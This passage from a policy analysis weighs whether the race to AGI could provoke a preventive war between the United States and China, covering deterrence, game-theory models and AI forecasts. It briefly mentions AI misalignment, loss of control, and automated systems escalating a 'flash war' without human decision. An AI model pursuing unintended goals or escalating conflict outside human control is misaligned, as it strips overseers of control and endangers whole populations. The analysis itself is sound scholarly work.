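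MAIM works only if AI facilities stay vulnerable, but Burdette and Demelash recommend making them harder to attack, and a government can't fully do both. Mueller adds that the United States would struggle to keep its AI industry vulnerable even if it wanted to, because the industry is large and mostly privately owned, with many redundant parts.

Other RAND proposals do not rely on the threat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States protect its AI industry and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience works even if the two governments disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. But it would do less to reassure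 a Chinese government that feared American superintelligence, because a well-protected American program would be even harder to stop.

### Ambiguity or speed

Kreps and Brundage disagree about which part of the approach to AGI is most dangerous. Kreps thinks it is the ambiguity. She relies on political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. The problem is worse when neither state can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, which is difficult with AI because progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. She compares the years before AGI with the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about each other's intentions led the United States and the Soviet Union into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

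Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate how the other side would be likely to react to a blockade or sanctions. If the two sides' systems gave similar answers, leaders would be less likely to misread each other. She concedes that such systems could make mistakes that escalate a crisis, especially if officials treated their forecasts as objective fact.

Brundage sees the speed of the race as the problem. Companies and governments that fear losing it will neglect safety and security, and he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Rapid progress also leaves little time to understand a rival's new capabilities before deciding how to respond. He wants governments to agree on safety standards and check compliance partly by tracking advanced chips and large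 data centers.

Kreps and Brundage emphasize different halves of Fearon's theory. Kreps worries mainly about private information, while Brundage's preventive war results from a commitment problem. The worked example gives some support to both. Ambiguity could push a leader's estimate of the probability of a harmful shift above 22% when no shift was coming. A shift that is harmless over five years can also cause a war if it happens in one year, and being able to watch it happen would not remove the motive to attack. Kreps's case for moving quickly therefore depends on both powers advancing together, or on AGI changing the balance of power less than AI-focused analysts expect.

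Transparency is a better-supported part of her argument. It would reduce false alarms at any speed, and Brundage's plan to track chips and data centers would produce much of the information she wants governments to have. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that keeps quiet, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

The theory of preventive war doesn't cover Brundage's "flash war", because automated systems would start it before any leader had weighed the costs. Mueller assumes that wars don't begin by accident and calls the historical evidence for this strong. But that evidence comes from wars in which people made the decisions, so it is weak evidence about forces that could escalate without them.

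### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race between two identical countries. Each chooses careful or accelerated development without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one reaches AGI first. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers harm from misuse of AI, loss of control over it and instability between great powers.

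A country will accelerate against a careful rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, that is, if the expected gain from a better chance of winning exceeds the added danger both countries share. With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25%, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table shows the results for one value of c below 2 and one above it.

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared cost is 1 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 3 |
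|---|---|---|
| Both develop carefully | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for the faster, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When the cost is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both were careful. When the cost is 3, each country should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is being careful or accelerating. So even if Washington and Beijing agreed that racing was too dangerous, each would need evidence that the other was holding back.

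Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the countries then care more about what they gain in the meantime and about the risk that cheating will set off a permanent race. Short timelines therefore make restraint harder to sustain. The result holds only if careful development benefits the countries more in the meantime than a race would, and if they can detect cheating.

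The model is of limited use for understanding preventive war, because neither country in it can attack the other. It also assumes that the two have the same information and the same payoffs. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the second country might benefit from the first one's work, and that China may care more about using AI than inventing it. Either possibility would weaken the incentive to race, as would anything that protected the loser, such as a nuclear deterrent that AGI couldn't defeat. Such protection would raise the loser's payoff, B, and narrow the gap between winning and losing.

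*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does allow attacks. In its simplest game, the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" that result from AGI, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can support restraint. Both papers find that cooperation becomes possible when the countries share a large enough danger, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

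All these results depend on the payoffs the modelers chose. Root's result, mutual sabotage, follows if sabotage is useful and has few drawbacks, which MAIM's critics dispute. Abraham and colleagues' result, a race, follows if coming first is worth much more than coming second. None of the RAND games uses payoffs estimated from evidence about the United States or China, so the games can't show how likely a war is.

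## Arguments over whether AGI would give a decisive advantage against a nuclear power

In the bargaining model, a declining state attacks only if it expects to lose a great deal of power quickly. Whether American AGI could cause China such a loss depends largely on whether it could take away China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in conventional or cyber warfare but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Only a "strategic monopoly", which would remove that threat and leave rivals at the state's mercy, is clearly a decisive advantage over a nuclear power.

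### The case that it would

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers that might make decades of military progress in a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and that a few months might be enough if AI were improving very rapidly.

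Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is an example of subnuclear dominance. To gain a strategic monopoly, an attacker would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation. AI-focused writers suggest several ways AGI could help with this.

Hackers would target the enemy's command system, meaning the satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Aschenbrenner expects that superhuman hacking could shut down whole militaries. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that cyberattack was the most plausible way for AI to disrupt a command system. He thought it might at least give an attacker time to find submarines and mobile launchers.

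Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes how a search for submarines and mobile launchers might work. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and satellites with lasers could detect even stationary submarines up to 200 meters down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. The same radar satellites could find mobile launchers on land.

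AI could also improve submarine detection faster than navies can adapt. *AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace, and the last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a prediction.

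An attacker that missed some of its rival's weapons could try to shoot them down after launch. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The obstacle has always been cost. Pimpale measures this by the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend $10 for every $1 the attacker spends. Pimpale expects AI to take over most of the engineering and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. If interceptors then cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio would favor defense.

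These numbers depend on AI making very large cost reductions. Pimpale says that AI could cut costs tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. A price of $100,000 would require a hundredfold cut. In the accounts he reports for two rocket companies, research, development and administration make up roughly 50% to 70% of spending. Even if AI did all that work for free, costs would fall only to between 30% and 50% of their present level. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale has some grounds for expecting this, because much of the price of a specialized part also comes from designing and testing it.

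Economic growth could make such projects affordable even without a large fall in unit costs. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year. If two equally large economies grew by 30% and 5% a year, the first would be more than eight times as large as the second after ten years. IAPS describes a similar path, in which the leader interferes with its rival's AI development while building an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

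### Fearon's reply

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues starts from the fact that a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion, even though its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny. Fearon compares great-power conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which size and strength decide, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win, even if it is weaker.

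AGI could give a decisive advantage against a nuclear power only by making possible a first strike that left the enemy unable to retaliate, or a near-perfect defense. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Winter-Levy points out that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine would be disastrous. Thousands of hardware and software components would have to work the first time, in an operation nobody could rehearse against the real target.

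Fearon's best argument is the lack of testing. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and that success against one doesn't affect the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A second attempt at each weapon would raise that to 99%, but only if the two attempts didn't fail for the same reasons. A good decoy or a flaw in the targeting software would defeat both, and the attacker couldn't know how common such shared failures were until the war began.

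Even a perfect missile shield might not stop a nuclear attack, because nuclear bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small devices into the enemy's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed or in remote orbits. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defense. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, those carrying missiles could operate in large lakes, beyond the reach of enemy ships. These options would make a disarming strike harder, but some could start the very crisis they were meant to deter, for example if the United States found a Chinese nuclear device hidden in an American port.

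Fearon expects states to guard against hacking by isolating their nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks. Crews could program missiles before launch so that they needed no further signals. Disabling a command system would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said in the same interview as Winter-Levy that British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The Soviet Union had a system for retaliating automatically.

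Fearon also argues that intelligence cannot make up for missing information. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a plan, AGI can't predict the choice before the order goes out. Wars depend on so many unseen interactions that nobody can forecast them reliably, and leaders would have no earlier cases to check AGI's estimate of success against. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that no computer could combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy hesitates to go that far. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern its hardest cases, and an attacker needs to solve only the case it faces.

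Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash leaders or officers, but he considers that power fanciful. He expects AGI to do more harm by helping individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

### Weisiger on intelligence and speed

Weisiger's argument comes from the study of conventional war, where opponents learn to avoid being predictable. If a defender chooses at random between two equally good positions, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, even the most intelligent attacker will guess right only half the time. Weisiger cites the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on a deception that could have failed and left the German army encircled. AGI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail.

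Randomness protects a defender less against an enemy with vast resources, because an attacker with enough drones could strike both possible positions instead of guessing between them. The robot factories Aschenbrenner predicts may therefore matter more to his case than the intelligence of AI strategists.

Weisiger replies that speed and mass invite countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. A weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AGI would constantly need replacement weapons, and its advance would depend on how fast factories could supply them. But the two sides in Ukraine have had years to adapt, whereas Iraq had only 100 hours in the 1991 ground war. Weisiger accepts that armies unprepared for modern warfare would fall further behind, but he expects smaller gains against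 an advanced military like China's.

He also doubts that victory would bring political control. The United States had overwhelming military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its preferred form of government on either. This is a good argument against expecting victory to bring world domination, but it is less reassuring to a government that fears attack, since an enemy could destroy the country's forces without wanting to govern its people.

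### Turning AGI into power

Military strength is only one of the ways in which AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China. CNAS listed five in its August 2026 paper:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, or loss of control over it
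- political effects that follow from AGI.

A country that won the race to AGI could end up weaker, because it would probably be among the first to suffer if it lost control of the system.

According to CNAS, AGI would bring military gains only if it could perform specific valuable tasks at a reasonable cost compared with other methods. A design for a better submarine detector is of no military use until someone builds thousands of detectors, puts them in the sea and trains a navy to act on the results. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and that an unprepared military would be unable to benefit from what it offers.

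Economists also disagree about whether an early lead would last. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leader and a follower under thousands of combinations of assumptions. The follower caught up in some simulations as technology spread, but in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, because wider use of AI improved the technology and the profits paid for more hardware. This could happen without an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human labor and that its developers can deploy it reliably, so his simulations leave out some of the difficulties that CNAS raises.

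Even lasting economic dominance would not remove a nuclear deterrent. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet can do little to change its behavior on matters it cares about. Wealth would be decisive only if it could pay for something like Pimpale's satellites and interceptors, and if those defenses worked.

CNAS still takes seriously the possibility that AGI would give a decisive advantage. It recommends that Washington rehearse how it might block a Chinese AGI program and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A government can consider risky action to keep a rival from getting AGI even if it is unsure what AGI would bring.

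### Temporary vulnerability

Fearon's countermeasures would take time to build. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. He cites a precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Very fast improvement in AI could create periods of greater vulnerability.

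How long a window lasts also depends on whether the threatened state notices it. If China needed three years to build decoys and disperse its missiles, it would have enough warning if the United States took four years to put thousands of satellites and interceptors into orbit. But better software might let American analysts find the same missiles in data they had already collected, and China might not notice for years. The United States would still need interceptors to shoot down any missiles that survived an attack, and China would see it building them. Even without knowing of a breakthrough, China could take cheap precautions such as moving launchers at night and covering roads with netting.

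A disarming strike might not need to be perfect. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute on this point. Most academics think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack, while American planners have tried for decades to limit the damage an enemy could do. The planners see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If AGI allowed the United States to destroy 90% of an arsenal of 300 missiles, 30 would remain, and missile defense might stop some of those. Most leaders would surely refuse to attack in peacetime, but they might decide differently if they thought nuclear war was about to start anyway.

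Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but sees more risk in an intense crisis or early in a war, when each side fears that the other will strike first. A temporary weakness in China's nuclear forces might therefore matter most during a confrontation over Taiwan, even if the confrontation began for reasons unrelated to AI.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein and Salib doubt that AGI could easily disable weapons based on simple, isolated technology. They worry more about what frightened governments would do to protect their arsenals, such as giving more people launch authority or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. Such measures could make accidents more likely even if deterrence survived AGI.

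### Conflict below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear weapons protect a country's most important interests much better than its lesser ones. Goldstein and Salib note that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. They argue that if China won the race to AGI, the United States could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its ability to project force abroad. For example, they doubt that it could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

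Fearon largely agrees. He writes that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize or hold territory that is not vital to a nuclear opponent. Better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AGI that protected its own side's networks while crippling the enemy's could also greatly help conventional operations, at least in the short run, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. Once both sides had AGI, he expects it would favor defenders, since attackers must expose themselves to cross ground. The same reasoning should apply to ships crossing the Taiwan Strait.

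Winter-Levy's reply is much stronger against the claim of a strategic monopoly than against the claim of subnuclear dominance. IAPS's premise was that China might lose its place as a great power. This could happen through a series of defeats over trade, technology and disputed territory, none of them worth a nuclear war. China could resist by raising the nuclear risk, as in Fearon's auction, but the threat would be hard to believe in a small dispute. Winter-Levy says attempts to coerce nuclear states with sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have a very mixed record. That record comes from human hackers and propagandists, so it is weaker evidence about what AGI could do.

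### Leaders who are wrong

Weisiger thinks military AI will be destabilizing only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Leaders could easily believe such claims. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response.

Doubt also affects the two sides differently. Suppose both governments put the chance that American AGI could disarm China at 10%. An American president would be very unlikely to attack at those odds, but Chinese leaders might find a 10% chance of losing their deterrent intolerable. They could put missiles on higher alert or sabotage American data centers. Pimpale expects states to react this way before anyone has built the systems he describes.

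Fearon's point that Washington can't test a disarming strike also weakens his own argument, because without a test Washington can't prove to Beijing that the strike would fail. His argument gives governments good reasons to stay calm, but it doesn't show that they will.

A Lowy Institute article describes a "suicide region", in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe but rush to build it because they are more afraid of losing. They would do this only if the winner would gain a near-total advantage, or if both governments think so. If Fearon is right that the advantage would be smaller, persuading leaders of this would remove much of the pressure to race.

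### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. It argues that those who want the United States to race for superintelligence must assume this and also that governments understand it and act rationally to survive. The paper adds that the gain in power must be sudden, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and that it must overcome nuclear deterrence.

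If all this is true, China also knows it, and has good reason to stop an American project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman think China might risk a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. They call such an attack preemptive, though by the usual definition it would be preventive. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

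- China doesn't realize how important superintelligence is, which contradicts the assumption that governments understand it.
- The United States keeps the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale.
- China believes it can win the race, in which case American victory is far from certain.

American statements have already given China cause for concern. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991". A Chinese planner who took this literally would expect China to remain permanently inferior.

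The argument shows that a supporter of racing can't treat China as rational when explaining why the United States must hurry and then assume that China won't respond. It doesn't show that China would attack, because a rational government might still think an attack futile or too dangerous. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that superintelligence would be decisive. If Fearon is right that it wouldn't be, the United States has less reason to race and China less reason to attack.

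Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement not to build superintelligence. They think both governments would prefer mutual restraint if each could verify that the other was complying, and that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, however, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the military and civilian uses of AI in general are so similar that inspectors would have to look deep into each country's military and economic secrets. Aschenbrenner doubts that any treaty would hold, because the temptation to break out would be too great.

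### What each position requires

AGI would give the United States a decisive advantage over China only if it could find or block nearly all of China's nuclear weapons, including those that China hid or delivered in unusual ways, before China could adapt. An American president would also have to trust an untested operation, or Chinese leaders would have to give in to the threat of one. The technology would not have to be as effective if the president were willing to lose several cities.

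Fearon's position could hold even if AGI is powerful and arrives soon. It requires China to keep enough nuclear weapons safe through every stage of the transition, and to be willing to use them if its survival is at stake. It also requires both sides to remember in a crisis that China can and would use them.

Even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, AGI might still decide a war over Taiwan. One side would have to gain a large conventional or cyber lead before the other caught up, and both would have to be willing to keep the war limited even if they were losing. It would take even less for AGI to cause a war. Leaders would only have to believe that they were about to lose their deterrent, or their place as a great power, and that an attack might prevent it.

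## Forecasts and history as evidence on whether security experts underrate new technology

Fearon and Weisiger rely partly on the record of past rivalries and wars. Many AI-focused analysts object that this record cannot include a shock that has never happened. They argue that security specialists judge the risk of war from decades in which technology changed the balance of power slowly, so they will underestimate the risk if AI changes it within a few years. To support this argument, an analyst has to show both that specialists underestimate AI's progress and that faster progress would make war more likely than specialists think.

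### Who makes the charge

A mild version comes from within the security field. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall how the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but failed to plan for the hardest events those trends might produce. Chorev and Predd don't predict when AGI will arrive, but they want leaders to be ready for AI-driven events that could come this decade, even if those leaders don't expect much of AI. An official who gave such events a 5% chance could accept this advice, just as people insure their houses against unlikely fires.

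None of the three surprises depended on a new invention. They show that planners miss shocks, but they are as much a reason to prepare for a sudden political crisis over Taiwan as for new technology.

Aschenbrenner makes the charge more sharply. In the introduction to *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. That group excludes nearly every specialist on China or war. He also criticized his own side, saying that people in San Francisco who herald AGI too often ignore national security.

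Some security professionals agree that their field has been slow to adapt to AI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University publication, says that until recently military and foreign-policy experts could laugh at AI futurists. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the current American defense program predates capable AI and cannot by itself protect the country against AI-enabled threats.

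The charge that security experts underrate new technology is unfair to the theory of preventive war. In Fearon's model, a large, sudden shift in power makes war more likely, and the model doesn't assume that technology changes slowly. The charge applies better to estimates based on past frequencies, and to surveys such as Stares's that leave out technological trends.

### Forecasts of AI progress

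METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

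Most forecasters expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. If that horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours about five months after the May result.

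According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups had already underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI researchers made one of the largest errors. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than a thousand of them was that AI would solve an open mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

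Forecasters underrated AI, but these results don't show whether security experts in particular did. Superforecasters are generalists, and the surveys did not score China specialists separately.

The boldest forecasts predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this figure to about 75%. Todd still considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

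Forecasters can also declare a forecast wrong too early. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI models would reach a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is well within her original range, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

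### Superhuman researchers in 2027, AGI in 2050

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts. The forecasters all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

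Their most important evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

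That number is uncertain. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. The same arithmetic gives an AI contribution of 1.1 to 2.5. At the low end, AI would barely have sped up research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

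The estimate surprised the AI Futures Project as well. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of that size by November was under 4% even in its most aggressive model. Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Such large revisions within a year suggest that the group was too confident in its earlier dates. Forecasting is difficult partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

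The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates, for a different milestone.

| Source | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
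| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from these definitions. AI might replace the researchers at an AI company long before it could do nearly all the work of lawyers, diplomats and head teachers. The panel's definition also requires AGI to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labor, and most of the panel to agree that it exists.

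Different definitions can't explain the whole gap. AI that was better than top experts at virtually all tasks would come close to the panel's standard, and Lifland and colleagues give such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it did, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which together imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered before METR's study of Anthropic appeared, so its members may since have moved closer to the AI Futures Project's estimates.

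### From AI forecasts to forecasts of war

The evidence of rapid progress comes mostly from work that a computer can check. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the metrics that sped up were mostly in programming and mathematics. AI did worse in METR's tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

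METR's estimate of the trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons.

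Real work may also be harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's data with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would not show skill at forecasting war. In Todd's results, superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting political events, did badly on AI. AI-focused analysts may do just as badly on political events. A fairer test would have both groups predict the same political events, such as whether a government will sabotage a rival's data center in 2027, and score their predictions.

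A specialist could also be badly wrong about AI and still estimate the risk of war almost correctly if AGI would add only about one percentage point to that risk, as the invented analyst C believed.

### Nuclear weapons from 1939 to 1949

The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask which historical cases a proposal relies on. Nuclear weapons seem to be the best case for the claim that security experts underrate new technology, because nothing like them had existed before. In early 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. That August, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that one bomb might destroy a port but might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry, and six years later a bomb dropped from a single aircraft destroyed Hiroshima.

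Strategists changed their minds within months of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bernard Brodie, until then an expert on naval warfare, argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to prevent them. Security experts can therefore recognize a revolutionary technology quickly, at least once they have seen its effects. Anyone judging AGI today has to do so before seeing them.

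The United States was the only nuclear power until August 1949, and its leaders knew the monopoly would not last. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies suggests this should have been a dangerous period. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had a bomb. President Truman did not attack, and publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

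The United States had practical reasons for restraint. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. American officials also thought they had more time before the Soviet Union had a bomb. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it.

These years show that a new weapon, a hostile rival and an expected loss of power are not enough to cause a preventive war. They are weaker evidence about AGI because a government could copy an AI system much faster than the United States could make plutonium. A president with thousands of effective weapons and an accurate forecast of the rival's progress might have decided differently.

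States attacked nuclear programs during the Second World War. Norwegian commandos sabotaged the heavy-water plant at Vemork in 1943 to hold back German research. In March 1945, American bombers destroyed a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, largely to keep it from the advancing Soviet army. The Oranienburg attack was preventive in the strict sense, because it aimed to weaken a future rival, but the war that made it possible had begun for other reasons. A war over Taiwan could similarly create an opportunity to attack data centers.

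### The bomber

Before the Second World War, many experts overrated a new technology, the bomber. The Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombers would decide wars quickly by breaking civilians' will to resist. In the late 1930s, British planners feared that German bombing could kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a war. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Bombing was also inaccurate. The Butt Report, a British review in 1941, found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. By the Gulf War of 1991, seventy years after Douhet's book, aircraft could reliably hit individual buildings, but most of the bombs they dropped were still unguided.

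Belief in the bomber's power affected diplomacy long before the technology matured. Fear of air attack was one reason British leaders gave way to Hitler at Munich in 1938. The exaggerated forecast made Britain more cautious, whereas Mueller worries that exaggerated claims about AGI could provoke a preventive attack. Britain's concession may still have made war more likely by teaching Hitler that threats worked.

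These two cases show that experts can overrate or underrate new technology, and that a leader who expects a technology to be decisive may either attack or give in. Two cases are too few to show how often predicted revolutions arrive on time.

### Ding's diffusion theory

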